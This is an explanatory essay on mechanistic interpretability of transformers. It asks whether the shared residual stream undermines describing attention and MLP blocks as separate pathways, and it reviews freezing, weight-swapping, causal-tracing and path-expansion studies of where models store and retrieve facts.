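# Does a shared residual stream undermine talk of separate pathways in transformers?

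## The residual stream and the argument that it rules out separate pathways

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Its attention blocks copy information from one token position to another, and its MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, a kind of small feed-forward network) process each position on its own. The two kinds of block differ in design and share no weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But every block takes its input from one running vector per token and adds its output back to that vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

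Researchers often describe attention and MLPs as separate pathways, with attention finding information in the text and MLPs supplying information learned in training. The shared residual stream casts doubt on this description because each kind of block reads a vector that includes what the other has written. How serious the doubt is depends on what "pathway" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

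### How a decoder-only transformer runs

Most language models today are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. The model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, along with a code for the token's position in many designs. In the original transformer $d$ was 512, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025); in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. The embedding vector, $h_0$, is the first state of the residual stream at that token's position.

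The stream then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. A layer here means one attention block followed by one MLP block.

An attention block consists of several attention heads. At the current position, a head turns the vector it reads into a query. It turns the vectors at the current and all earlier positions into keys and values. The head compares its query with each key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values in those proportions. For position $i$:

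$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The four $W$ matrices are the head's weights, and $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sentence begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", a head might put most of its attention weight on "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could refer to. The heads in a block run in parallel, and the block's output is the sum of their outputs.

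An MLP block has no sum over positions. It applies the same small network at each one:

$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = W_2\, g(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function; the original transformer used one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's middle layer is usually wider than the stream. In the original transformer, the middle layer had 2,048 numbers and the stream had 512.

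Before any block reads the stream, a step called normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the vector's $d$ entries, subtracts the one and divides by the other, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{s} + \beta$$

With that in place, a layer numbered $\ell$ does the following at each position:

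$$a_\ell = \text{Attn}_\ell(N(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell$$

$$m_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell(N(h'_\ell)), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + m_\ell$$

(The attention block also reads the streams at earlier positions, which the notation hides.) Substituting each line into the next gives an identity that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to the study of these models' internals:

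$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Normalisation doesn't change this sum, because it acts only on the copy that a block reads.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

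*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a stream that blocks read from and write to. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the stronger claim, that the stream is the only channel between components, as a formal proposition. Layer order limits what the channel can carry between positions, because a head in layer 5 can read only what the streams at other positions held on entry to layer 5. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a head may therefore have to compute something that an earlier position also computes, but in a later layer.

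A later block can add the negative of what an earlier one wrote, so a term can be in the sum even though its information is no longer there to use. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and MLP neurons doing this. The stream also tends to grow in magnitude with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this problem dilution.

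Some recent models have given up the plain sum. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the stream at each position is a small stack of vectors, $X_\ell$, and a block $F_\ell$ updates it by

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ hold mixing weights that the model partly computes from the stream itself. The team behind the Kimi models replaced the sum with attention over earlier outputs, a scheme that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out in detail: each block takes a softmax-weighted mixture in place of an equal-weight total. The identity fails as written in both designs. What survives is the fact that earlier outputs arrive. DeepSeek's formulas keep every mixing weight above zero, and a softmax never returns exactly zero, so each earlier output still reaches each later block in some amount. The argument against separate pathways needs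 little more than that.

### What people mean by separate pathways

Suppose a prompt says that Anna left her keys in the blue drawer and, some lines later, ends with "Anna's keys are in the". The next word is in the text, and the model has to find it. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", the next word isn't in the text and has to come from the weights. On the usual view, attention handles the first case and the MLPs handle the second. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) describe this convention slightly differently in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, writing that feed-forward and attention layers are "often associated to knowledge and reasoning, respectively".

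One can read the first matrix of an MLP as a list of keys and the second as a list of values. The block compares its input with every key and adds each value to the stream in proportion to how well its key matches. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts this reading and places factual knowledge in the value vectors. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists as a hypothesis the idea that feed-forward layers encode knowledge, which seems right at this stage. The corresponding description of attention is that it routes information between positions.

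Barez and colleagues describe a "functional separation" between attention and MLPs, but they qualify it. They write that attention "primarily" routes and combines information across positions and that MLPs "often" transform features and retrieve facts, and they mention the interaction between the two as something to study.

"Pathway" can also mean a route that can run through both attention and MLP blocks. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) looks for the connections through which a number placed in a prompt pulls a model's later estimate towards it. Links from one attention component to another made up roughly 68–80% of the highest-scoring connections. MLPs were involved mainly through links to and from attention, and there was little sign of a circuit made of MLPs alone. This use of the word does not imply that attention and MLPs work separately. The dispute below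 is about the other sense, in which each type of block is a pathway with its own job.

### Two inferences from the same wiring

One argument is that attention blocks and MLP blocks have separate functions because they are separate components with separate weights.

This argument is partly right. The MLP formula contains $x_i$ and no other position, so we know without any experiment that an MLP cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text. But separate weights don't imply separate functions. GPT-3 has 96 layers and hence 192 blocks, each with its own weights, so by the same reasoning it would have 192 functions, not the two usually described. The attention formula also doesn't prevent attention from storing knowledge. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. One association they read off the weights of an attention head raises the probability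 of "nes" when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K". "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament. So the design guarantees that only attention moves information between positions, but it doesn't determine which blocks store what.

The opposite inference starts from the stream:

1. Every block reads the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs.
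2. So what a block computes depends on earlier blocks of both kinds.
3. Separate pathways must not depend on each other.
4. So attention blocks and MLP blocks are not separate pathways.

Kerce and Fox (2026) come close to this in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*. They object that standard transformers entangle all computation in a single stream, which makes it "intractable" to work out which component performs which function. Their conclusion is about what researchers can find out, while (4) is about what exists, so one could agree that the shared stream makes functions hard to identify and still think that the functions exist.

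Step (1) restates the identity, except that the first attention block has only embeddings to read. The dependence in (2) looks real in some clear cases. Within a layer, the MLP reads the stream just after attention has added to it, so the most recent addition to its input is always an attention output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives an example in which an MLP combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a representation of the bridge itself, which it can do only after an attention head has brought "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge".

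Still, (1) supports only the claim that a block *can* depend on the earlier ones. A block reads the sum through its own weights, and weights can ignore most of what is in front of them. Leave normalisation aside for a moment and take an MLP neuron that reads the stream along a direction $r$. Its input is

$$r \cdot h'_\ell = r \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} r \cdot a_k + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1} r \cdot m_k$$

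and any term at right angles to $r$ contributes exactly zero. If a head only ever adds to the first entry of the vector and the neuron reads only the third, the head's output is in the sum and makes no difference to the neuron. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes heads and neurons in these terms, each reading from and writing to subspaces (sets of directions) of its own, and counts two of them as connected only if those subspaces line up far better than chance would have it.

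Normalisation lets some dependence back in, because $\mu$ and $s$ come from the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues show that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation that one can merge into the reading weights, along with the learned scale and shift, apart from a constant. That leaves only the division by $s$, a single number per position that scales everything the block reads by the same factor. On a strict reading, then, (2) is true of practically any transformer, but it is a weak premise if this shared scaling is all that links two blocks. The more interesting version of (2) is that later blocks use the content that earlier blocks of the other kind wrote, and one has to measure how far that holds in a trained model.

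Step (3) may also be too strict, because one component can depend on another's output and still do a different job, as a typesetter depends on a translator. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model assembles a word split into two tokens. It uses patching, which copies one component's output from one run into another and measures how much of the gap between the runs closes. For 6,254 pairs of words with the same first token, patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Where the first tokens differed, the attention patch closed most of the gap. The paper interprets these results to mean that attention carries over the first token's information and the MLP composes it with the token already in place. The two contributions can be distinguished quite clearly, but they would not count as separate under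 (3) because the MLP operates on what attention delivered.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for memorised sequences. Attention heads learn to represent which sequence the model is processing, and the MLPs, which hold the memories, use that representation to retrieve the continuation. The paper calls this a functional division, although neither part is of much use alone.

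It can still be reasonable to demand (3). Someone who wants to delete a fact by editing an MLP, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, needs something close to full independence, and Kerce and Fox cite earlier work in which other components took over the computation after a targeted intervention. Someone who only wants to say that two parts do different jobs could use a weaker criterion, such as that damage to either part impairs its own task but not the other's.

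## Whether attention and MLP blocks do different jobs

Attention blocks and MLP blocks could do different jobs in three senses. They could perform different operations, so that one kind of block can compute things the other can't. They could store different content, for example if the MLP weights hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France and the attention weights don't. Or they could be responsible for different behaviours, so that changing attention alters one ability and changing the MLPs alters another.

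The formulas determine which operation a block performs, but we need separate evidence to say what it stores or which behaviours it is responsible for. Testing whether a kind of block stores a fact requires intervening on its weights. If it does store the fact, replacing its weights with ones that never learned the fact should remove it, and putting the original weights back should restore it, whatever the other blocks have learned in the meantime. Responsibility for a behaviour is a weaker notion than storage. For example, an attention head that carries a country's name to the position where the model recalls the capital is partly responsible for the answer, even if the head's weights store no geographical facts.

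### Attention alone moves information between positions

An MLP block works on each position separately, so the derivative $\partial m_i / \partial x_j$ of its output at position $i$ with respect to its input at position $j$ is zero whenever $j \neq i$. The embedding table, the normalisation steps and the unembedding matrix also handle one position at a time, so attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions (hybrid models add state-space layers, which can also do this). Without attention, the prediction at each position could depend only on the token there and its place in the text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports a test of this in which one-layer models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn random sequences of 100 bits.

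None of this keeps MLPs out of tasks that depend on context. The derivative is zero for an MLP taken alone, but the MLP's input includes $a_i$, the output of the attention block just before it. If $h_j$ is the stream at an earlier position $j$ on entry to the layer, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial h_j} = J_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial h_j}$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative of the MLP's output with respect to its input, normalisation included. This is generally not zero. So from the first layer on, an MLP can respond to anything that attention has fetched. (In designs that run a layer's two blocks side by side, this starts at the second layer.)

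MLPs also influence attention, because a head computes its queries and keys from streams that earlier MLPs have written to. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) fixed the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. Training can change a head's attention pattern in such a model only by changing the vectors that other weights put into the stream.

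The model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary transformer on a retrieval task, scoring 97.01% against 100%. It read up to 30 key–value pairs and then one of the keys again, and had to give the matching value. It had formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Dong and colleagues also built MixiT, a variant in which a fixed random matrix mixes the positions in the same way for every text. Its accuracy on the task was 11.24%.

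Retrieval therefore needs attention that responds to the text, but much of the learning behind it can happen outside the query and key weights. The embeddings, the MLPs and attention's value matrices could all adapt in this experiment, so the result can't be attributed to the MLPs in particular. It is still a clear reason not to infer a block's function from its own weights.

### Training with one kind of block frozen

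Dong and colleagues tested memorisation as well. They generated $512^2$ (about 262,000) random key–value pairs, which a model could learn only by rote. Each value was one of 512 numbers, so a pair carries 9 bits, and they measured storage as

$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{9 \times 512^2 \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{number of trainable weights}}$$

| Frozen at random values | Pairs memorised | Bits per parameter | Retrieval accuracy |
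|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 | 97.01% |
| The whole attention pattern (MixiT) | 67% | 2.18 | 11.24% |
| MLPs | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for frozen MLPs and frozen queries and keys, but the arithmetic agrees with the table.)

This partly fits the usual view. With frozen MLPs the model retrieves perfectly and memorises badly, while MixiT memorises fairly well and can hardly retrieve. However, storage also rises from 2.25 to 2.98 bits per parameter when the query and key matrices are trained. The increase is more than those matrices could plausibly hold themselves. They make up only 8% of the full model's trainable weights, yet the model memorises 31% fewer pairs when they are frozen. That is a loss of about 11 bits per frozen weight, in a model that stores about 3 bits per weight.

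The most likely explanation is that trained attention lets the other weights store more, which is roughly what Dong and colleagues mean when they write that MLPs and attention "collaborate". The benefit may be larger than measured, because the fully trained model got every pair right and might have learned more pairs if it had been given more. So the experiment supports both the claim that MLPs do most of the storage and the claim that they collaborate with attention, at least in models with fewer than 800,000 trainable weights.

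*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on a real language model, a partly trained copy of Pythia 160M, which has about 160 million weights. The researchers inserted new passages into its training text and trained three versions. Training could change only the MLP weights in the first, only the attention weights in the second, and all the weights in the third. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the version with frozen attention weights learned to reproduce 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable version. When it appeared once in every 50,000, neither of the partly frozen versions could memorise a passage.

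Huang and colleagues conclude that MLPs are strictly necessary for verbatim memorisation, and that the model can mostly reuse the attention it learned from ordinary text. The claim about MLPs seems too strong. The MLPs contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads 17%, so the attention-only version also had about half the capacity. The result at the lower frequency is ambiguous too. Both kinds of block may have to adapt when there are few repetitions, or a model with fewer trainable weights may learn more slowly.

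Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that both attention and MLP blocks store information about memorised passages. They trained a twin model on nearly the same text, without the passages. They then gave a block in the twin the input that the corresponding block received in the model that had memorised them. In most layers, for both kinds of block, the twin's own weights could turn this input into the next memorised token in more than half of the cases where copying the block's output worked. The share fell to around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4. The weights of these two MLPs and two attention blocks therefore probably hold information specific to the passages.

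More recent work supports the view that MLPs are sufficient for storing new facts. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts about years, founders, places and counts. The model recalled 99.0% of them when every attention weight was frozen and 98.8% when nothing was frozen. This result doesn't show where the facts go when attention is free to change, since a model can store facts in a place it doesn't strictly need.

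In the same experiment, freezing attention did little to protect the model's performance. Before this training, the model scored 0.577 on the worst of three multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 0.25. The score fell to 0.263 after training all the weights, and to 0.356 after training with attention frozen. Some of the damage presumably comes from the changed MLP weights themselves. But Aguilar also points out that freezing fixes only the function from a block's input to its output, so the frozen blocks still read a stream that the retrained blocks have altered.

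To isolate that effect, Aguilar used VGG-8, a small image network that allows the connections from retrained units into frozen ones to be cut. With 70% of the units frozen and those connections cut, the network kept 57.33% accuracy on the old task when the frozen units were chosen carefully. With the connections open, choosing the units carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. A transformer's shared stream leaves such connections open by default, so a block can lose its function even if its weights don't change.

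Attention can store facts too. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), researchers wrote new facts into either the attention weights alone or the MLP weights alone. Given the same budget of changes, the two absorbed amounts within 11% of each other, and writing to attention did the least damage to the model's general language ability. But on 73 two-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts, it could still combine facts taken from real text when they were stored in the MLPs, but not when they were stored in attention. Facts in the two places may therefore not be equally usable.

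### Moving trained weights from one model to another

Freezing mostly shows what a block *can* learn. Moving its trained weights into another model can show what those weights store. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports the most direct swap. Researchers trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random bit sequences for 40,000 steps, then replaced the whole set with new sequences and trained for another 40,000 steps, after which the models had lost the original set. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the original sequences at above-chance accuracy.

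This is good evidence that the MLP weights held information about particular sequences, because the attention weights came from a model that had forgotten them. It doesn't show that the MLP weights held all of that information. The opposite hybrid, with early attention weights and late MLP weights, would test whether attention also held some, but the paper doesn't report one. Above-chance recall may also be well short of full recall.

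A further measurement supports the paper's view that attention identifies the sequence for the MLP. A simple classifier could tell which sequence the model was reading more than 80% of the time from the attention output alone, even for sequences that were not in the training data, but well under 50% of the time from the MLP output. So the evidence favours both storage in the MLP and collaboration between attention and the MLP in using what is stored. But these models have only one layer, so no later attention block reads what the MLP writes. In a language model with dozens of layers, attention also depends on the output of earlier MLPs.

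Researchers can also build this division into a model on purpose. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), they trained a single attention layer on a dummy task, froze it, and inserted an MLP trained separately on a random set of facts. Because they put the facts in the MLP themselves, this kind of model can't show where ordinary training would put them.

*Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) tried a different kind of swap in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. It copied weights from a model with softmax attention into one with linear attention, which takes less compute. Copying only the MLPs kept most of the benefit of the original training, while copying only the attention weights gave no reliable benefit. What the MLPs had learned evidently did not depend much on the exact attention operation. The attention result is harder to interpret, because weights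 that hold a lot of information for one operation can still be useless in another.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) challenge the neatest version of the storage view in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on invented facts about which actors appeared in a film together. Then they replaced selected weight matrices in one model with those of another, but only while the model processed chosen tokens. Unlike patching, this leaves the stream's earlier contents in place and changes what a block does with them.

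To separate the facts from the format, Nief and colleagues trained two models:

- A "relation" model saw each pairing in both orders, so it could complete "B starred in a film with" as well as "A starred in a film with".
- A "task" model saw only one order. It learned the style of sentence, but models trained this way generally can't reverse a fact, so it lacked the answers in the order that the test used.

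Nief and colleagues then moved matrices from the relation model into the task model at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving the MLPs and the attention output matrices ($W_O$ in the formula for a head) from the last quarter of the layers restored most of the performance. Moving the MLPs without $W_O$ worked clearly worse, which surprised them. The query, key and value matrices made little difference as long as they came from a model that had learned the format.

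$W_O$ is part of the attention block, so the weights that mattered for these particular facts were in both attention and MLP blocks. One could instead say that the query, key and value matrices handle the format and everything after them handles the facts, but that split would not separate attention blocks from MLP blocks. The pattern also isn't universal, since recall at the last token was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

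These swaps all concern stored content, whereas *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines which parts of a model are responsible for how far a cue in the prompt sways its answer. Researchers recorded the attention patterns of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and imposed them on another without changing any weights. Swapping the patterns in a middle band of layers transferred much of the difference in behaviour, with scores from 0.61 to 0.73 across the Tulu and OLMo models. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. Ten control sets of layers scored between −0.29 and 0.14, but two random sets in Tulu scored 0.63 to 0.74, so Tulu failed the specificity test the researchers had set in advance. Both random sets included layer 17, which the researchers classed as a "writer" layer.

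The swap shows that attention patterns cause the behaviour in the ordinary sense, but not that the behaviour is located in the attention blocks' weights. The first checkpoint computed those patterns from its own residual stream, which includes MLP outputs, and the model with random queries and keys shows how much a pattern can depend on weights elsewhere.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

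The view that MLPs store facts owes much to a series of experiments from 2022 and 2023, which didn't train or swap weights at all. Meng and colleagues introduced the main method, causal tracing, in 2022. It compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is":

1. A clean run, in which the model gives the right answer.
2. A corrupted run, in which noise added to the embedding of the subject ("France") makes the right answer less likely.
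3. A restored run, which repeats the corrupted one but sets one block's output at one position back to its clean value.

The block's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus the probability of that answer in the corrupted run. In GPT-style models, this effect was large for early-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject.

A three-stage account grew out of this and later work, including a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. First, early attention gathers the tokens of a name at the name's last token. Early MLPs then add what the model has learned about that entity. Finally, later attention extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for. Even in its original form, this account describes attention and MLPs working together, and only the middle stage concerns where the facts are stored.

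Tracing is also weaker evidence about storage than a weight swap. If restoring an MLP's output restores the answer, the MLP may have retrieved the fact from its weights, or it may have passed on something that earlier blocks had already retrieved. Nief and colleagues raise this objection to patching in general.

The results also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Restoring early MLPs had the larger effect in most GPT and LLaMA models, but restoring early attention had a large effect in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen.

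Choe and colleagues then tried the reverse. They restored the state of the stream but held the attention or the MLP output at its corrupted value, in the layers where that block type's effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, doing this to attention removed 8% of the effect and doing it to the MLPs removed 84%, which appears to contradict the first result. In a third test, they set the blocks' outputs to zero over five consecutive layers. Blocking early attention this way did substantial harm in most Qwen models and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the split doesn't follow model families neatly.

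Choe and colleagues trust the third test most and conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention. They suggest that the second test gave a weak result because information can bypass a disrupted attention layer. It seems at least as good an explanation that early attention in these models may supply something the MLPs need to recall the fact. In that case, restoring early attention's output would restore the answer, and disabling the MLPs would still ruin it. The tests show that both kinds of block matter in Qwen, but they can't show which one stores the facts.

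The older pattern does hold elsewhere. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Early attention also contributed in Qwen, as before, and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights. Restoring any single layer had little effect, so the researchers had to restore several neighbouring layers together. This suggests that recall is spread over several blocks.

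Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured this spread. For 2,000 facts in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for a minimal list of layers that had to process the subject before the model could answer. They gave the layers not on the list the activations of a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel, and checked that the model still answered correctly for Merkel. The lists averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers. In just over 80% of cases, an alternative list, usually longer and deeper, also worked, although Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation.

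They call the common view that particular MLP layers store particular facts "simplistic and misleading". Their results are strong evidence against a single layer storing a fact. They are weaker evidence against MLPs as the *type* of block that stores facts, because the unit of analysis is a whole layer, including both its attention block and its MLP. The results are compatible with every fact being stored in MLP weights, spread over half a dozen layers. But those MLPs would not be enough on their own. In about half of LLaMA's main lists and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass information about the subject to later tokens, which only attention can do.

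## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

In many of the recall experiments, the answer depended on an attention block and an MLP acting in sequence, which makes it hard to credit either type of block alone. A path describes the whole sequence by listing, in order, the blocks or heads that information could pass through from the embedding to the output, skipping all the others. For some simple networks, the output exactly equals a sum with one term for each path, called a path expansion. If the terms are separate, a path might be a better candidate for a "pathway" than a type of block is, and the shared stream would not be an obstacle.

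### Two linear blocks

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. An attention block multiplies what it reads by $A = 0.5$ and adds the result to the stream, which becomes 1.5. An MLP block then multiplies what it reads by $M = 2$ and adds the result, 3, for a final value of 4.5. In symbols:

$$(1+M)(1+A) = 1 + A + M + MA = 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5$$

The term $1$ is the direct path, which skips both blocks. $A$ is the path through attention only, $M$ through the MLP only, and $MA$ through attention and then the MLP. Adding the outputs block by block gives the same total, $1 + 0.5 + 3$, but the path expansion also splits the MLP's 3 into 2 from the embedding and 1 from attention's output.

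The $MA$ term belongs to neither block alone. Removing attention lowers the output by 1.5, and removing the MLP lowers it by 3. These add up to 4.5, but removing both blocks lowers the output by only 3.5. The difference of 1 is the $MA$ term, which disappears in both single removals and so gets counted twice. It is an interaction, a part of the effect that exists only when both blocks are present. Any division of the output between attention and the MLP therefore needs a convention for assigning this term.

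The algebra also works for vectors, with matrices in place of $A$ and $M$, as long as we keep the matrices in order. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, give the general form for $L$ linear blocks with matrices $B_1, \dots, B_L$, an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,L\}} W_U\, B_S\, W_E$$

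Here $S$ is the set of blocks that a path passes through, and $B_S$ is the product of their matrices, with later blocks on the left. The direct path has $B_\emptyset = I$, the identity matrix. Each block is either in $S$ or not, so there are $2^L$ paths.

The derivation requires every block to be linear, meaning that its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input. MLPs contain a nonlinear function, so the expansion isn't exact for an ordinary transformer.

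### One attention layer

Elhage and colleagues got around the problem by studying transformers with no MLPs. They also left out biases and set normalisation aside. Write $t_j$ for a vector that has a 1 in the place of the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $W_{OV}^h$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of head $h$. The logits at position $i$ of a one-layer model are then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

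where $A^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight, as in the formula for a head, and not the multiplier from the example above.

The first term is the direct path. It uses only the current token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is the path through one head.

A head's term has two factors. The attention weight determines how much the head takes from each position, and the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ determines how a token affects the logits once the head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found that this split causes mistakes. If a single head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because what it writes when it attends to "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

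This formula is not yet a linear function of the tokens, because the attention weights come from a softmax over queries and keys, which the head computes from the same tokens. To make it linear, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns as fixed numbers, regardless of the queries and keys. In the second run, each head only takes a weighted sum and multiplies it by matrices, so the model is linear and the expansion is exact.

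Because the attention patterns are frozen, the sum describes only one text at a time. The matrices are the same for every text, but the attention weights that multiply them change. Normalisation needs similar treatment, since its division by $s$ also depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable reweighting of all the paths that run through that normalisation step. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different sets of layers.

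### Two attention layers and virtual heads

In a two-layer model, the heads of the second layer read the embedding plus whatever the first layer added. With the patterns frozen, multiplying out gives the direct path and the single-head terms as before, now with heads from both layers, plus a new group of terms:

$$\sum_{h_1,\,h_2} \sum_{j \le i} \left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_j$$

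Here $A^h$ without subscripts is the whole matrix of head $h$'s attention weights. The outer sum runs over every pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, and its terms correspond to $MA$ in the two-number example.

Elhage and colleagues call each of these pairs a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its matrix is the product of their matrices. For example, if both heads always attend to the previous token, the first copies information from position 6 to position 7, and the second copies it from position 7 to position 8. The virtual head therefore attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back.

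With 12 heads in each layer, the usual number in their models, the expansion has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already proved the same decomposition for attention networks of any depth. In each of $L$ layers, a path goes through one of $H$ heads or skips the layer, so there are $(H+1)^L$ paths, of which $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ pass through exactly $l$ heads. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and 12 layers of 12 heads give about 23 trillion.

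### Influence on where a head looks

A second-layer head reads the stream three times, through its query, key and value matrices, and a first-layer head can affect it through any of them. In value composition, the later head copies what the earlier head wrote, which creates a virtual head. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and in key composition it changes the keys at other positions that the query is compared with.

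Query and key composition alter the attention pattern, so they have no terms of their own in the output sum. They do have terms in a different sum. Write the stream that the later head reads as $e + o$, where $e$ is the embedding and $o$ is what the first layer added. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is, apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

$$(e_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j + o_j) = \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{embeddings only}} + \underbrace{o_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{o_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j}_{\text{both}}$$

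The softmax then turns the scores into weights, which multiply the values. A term in the score can therefore change the size of an output term, but it is never added to the output.

Suppose a later head reads two positions, with values of 10 and 0. If the two attention scores are equal, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the head writes 5. If an earlier head raises the first score by 1.1 without changing either value, the weights become about 0.75 and 0.25, and the later head writes about 7.5. The earlier head caused a third of this output. But the frozen expansion treats 0.75 as a fixed weight, so it assigns all 7.5 to the later head's own path and nothing to any path through the earlier head.

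Induction heads depend on this kind of influence. At each position, a first-layer head writes which token came just before. The second-layer induction head builds its keys from that information and compares them with a query for the current token. It therefore finds the position *after* an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token there. The copying appears in the output sum as an ordinary single-head term. That term does not include the first-layer head, even though the induction head would attend to the wrong position without it.

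The omission matters in large models too. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis with frozen attention patterns had found a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the answer. That finding is correct, but it leaves out why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

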